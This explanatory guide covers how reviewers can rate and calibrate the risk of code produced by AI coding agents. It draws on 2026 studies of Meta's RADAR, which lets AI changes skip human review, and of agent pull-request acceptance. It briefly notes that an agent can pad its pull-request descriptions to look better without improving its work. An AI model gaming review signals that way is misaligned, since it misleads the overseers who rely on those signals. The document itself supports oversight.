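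A better risk ranking helps only if people act on it. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomized trial on 15,794 code changes in the riskiest 5% at Meta. Half of the changes got an extra reviewer and a warning that their authors could override, while the rest followed the usual process. In the group with the extra reviewer and warning, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more ended up below the high-risk threshold, while processing time rose by only 0.45%. But the trial measured risk scores, not incidents, and authors may sometimes have lowered the score without making the change safer.

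Meta also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has assessed more than 535,000 changes. An AI source with a strong safety record can skip human review for the lowest-scoring 50% of changes, and a less established source for the lowest-scoring 20%. To skip human review, a change must also pass fixed rules and a review by a language model. Some code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules, always goes to a person, however low its score.

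Developers reverted RADAR-assessed changes a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate for those changes was one-fiftieth as high. These results are encouraging, but RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so the selected changes would probably have caused fewer incidents under ordinary review too. The comparison also doesn't show how many errors a human reviewer would have caught.

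### Predicting review outcomes for agents' code

Several 2026 studies apply similar methods to pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents. Most predict how much attention a change will receive or whether a project will accept it, neither of which is the same as inherent risk.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests by agents. They defined high-effort pull requests as the 20% with the most reviews and comments, and predicted them from information available at submission, such as the files changed and the description's length. A maintainer who examined the 20% with the highest predicted effort would find 69% of the high-effort pull requests.

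| Predictor | AUROC, later pull requests | AUROC, unseen repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change alone | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| All features | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Size alone did almost as well as all the measures combined on later pull requests, which again suggests that the measures overlap. But size was much less predictive in new repositories, so a team shouldn't copy another team's size limits.

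Predicting acceptance is harder than a high F1 score can make it look. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* reports an F1 score of 0.958. This score combines the share of predicted acceptances that were right with the share of actual acceptances found. But projects had accepted about 92% of the pull requests, so always predicting acceptance scored 0.957. The AUROC was only 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The lengths of the description and title mattered more to the prediction than most measures of the change itself. A reviewer should be wary of using these lengths to rate risk, because an agent can easily write a longer description without improving its work.

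Rejections are a poor measure of agent errors. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected pull requests by hand and found that only 35.7% had clearly failed because of the agent's work. Another 31.2% were duplicates, had become inactive or had some other workflow problem, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

This can reverse a comparison between agents. In the wider collection, projects rejected 46% of pull requests by the coding agent Devin and 29% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Multiplying each rejection rate by the share of that agent's rejections that were clear failures gives about 11% for Devin and 14% for Codex. If the unexplained rejections also count as failures, the rates are about 25% and 24%. A reviewer who used the rejection rates as base rates would wrongly conclude that Devin's work was much riskier.

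Accepted work may have had errors too. Reviewers had given feedback or made corrections on 15.4% of the 364 accepted pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected.

The type of work and the results of automated checks also predict acceptance. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that documentation and build tasks were accepted most often, and bug fixes and performance improvements least often. Each additional failed automated check lowered the odds of acceptance by about 15%. A check that runs after the handover is a control, though, so its failure shouldn't also raise the estimate of inherent risk.

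A reviewer can't rate a change's risk just from knowing that an agent wrote it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain a change that later caused a bug, but people may have given agents easier work.

### Can anyone separate inherent risk from control risk?

The distinction is often hard to draw in practice, because an agent tests its own work and most records include only deliverables that have already passed other checks. Reviewers can still use the distinction if they draw the line at the handover, but they cannot recover a failure rate that nobody recorded.

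A reviewer can still use a mixed record, because the formula requires only the combined risk before review. If 8% of deliverables that passed the team's tests turned out to be wrong, the reviewer can divide the target by 8%, as long as they don't also count the tests as a control.

A reviewer needs separate figures for inherent risk and the effectiveness of the controls when the controls change. Suppose the tests pass all good work and 40% of bad work. If 8% of the work that passes is bad, the inherent risk is about 18%. If the tests stop working, the risk before review rises from 8% to about 18%, but a reviewer who knows only the combined rate can't tell how much it has risen.

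### Do the numbers give a false sense of precision?

The inherent risk of 34% in the example is less exact than it looks, because it depends on 40 earlier features, a slope from other tasks and a guess about human time.

Replacing the numbers with words doesn't remove the uncertainty. If "medium" means an inherent risk between 15% and 45%, a 5% target allows a detection risk from 11% to 33%, so two reviewers could agree on "medium" and plan very different checks. With a number, they can also find out later whether they were wrong.

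A better safeguard is to calculate the band at both ends of the range. The migration stays in the very high band throughout, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. The feature is in the high band at 34% and 54% but the moderate band at 19%, so more evidence could save some review time. Small differences within a band, such as 34% versus 38%, shouldn't change the plan.

### Should thin evidence mean the maximum rating?

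IAASB staff explain that auditors set control risk at its maximum when they do not plan to test the controls. Setting inherent risk at 100% might seem just as prudent when an agent has little or no record.

Rating every unfamiliar task at the maximum would be safe if review time were unlimited. When time is limited, this rule gives a simple new job the same rating as a dangerous one, so the rating can't help the reviewer choose between them. Meta's system instead applies a stricter threshold to less established AI sources, but some of their changes still qualify.

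The disagreement matters less when the range is already wide. If a new task's inherent risk could be from 10% to 60%, a reviewer with a 5% target can accept a detection risk of about 8% using the top of the range, or 5% using the maximum of 100%. The task is in the high band either way. The choice matters more for a short, clear task whose range is 5% to 20%. The reviewer can accept a detection risk of 25% using the top of that range, but using the maximum would reduce it to 5%, making the review five times as strict.

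The top of the range is a reasonable default when evidence is thin. The maximum rating makes sense if an error could do severe, irreversible harm and nobody can name a comparable task. That rating should be temporary, because the first few thorough checks will start to build a track record.

### How to check the ratings

To find out whether the ratings are right, the reviewer can fully review a random sample from every band, including the low one. For each sample, they add up the estimated inherent risks to get the expected number of errors, then compare it with the number found. The table shows what to expect from 30 deliverables in each band, using invented average risks:

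| Band | Average estimated risk | Expected errors in 30 | Errors consistent with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1.5 | 0 to 4 |
| Moderate | 25% | 7.5 | 3 to 12 |
| High | 45% | 13.5 | 8 to 19 |

Five errors in a sample of 30 from the low band would be a warning, because a true rate of 5% would produce five or more errors less than 2% of the time. But even a sample of 30 with no errors would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%.

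The pattern of errors across bands suggests what to correct. If every band has more errors than expected but the bands are still in the right order, the starting failure rate is probably too low. If tasks in the moderate band fail as often as those in the high band, at least one predictor isn't separating good work from bad.

Recording each adjustment helps the reviewer find any that are wrong. Suppose the reviewer doubled the odds of failure for 40 deliverables because their instructions were unclear. The reviewer expected 18 to be wrong, but only 11 were, so the actual odds of failure were less than half the predicted odds. If the estimates for comparable tasks with clear instructions were accurate, the factor for unclear instructions should be close to 1, not 2.

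The person doing the full review should not know the band, because someone who expects an error may look harder for it.

Reviewers need to recheck ratings when the agent, its tools or the work changes. *KG-Commit* notes that even established defect-prediction models get worse over time as the kinds of changes that cause bugs shift. Checking a fresh sample after a model update will show whether the old factors still apply.
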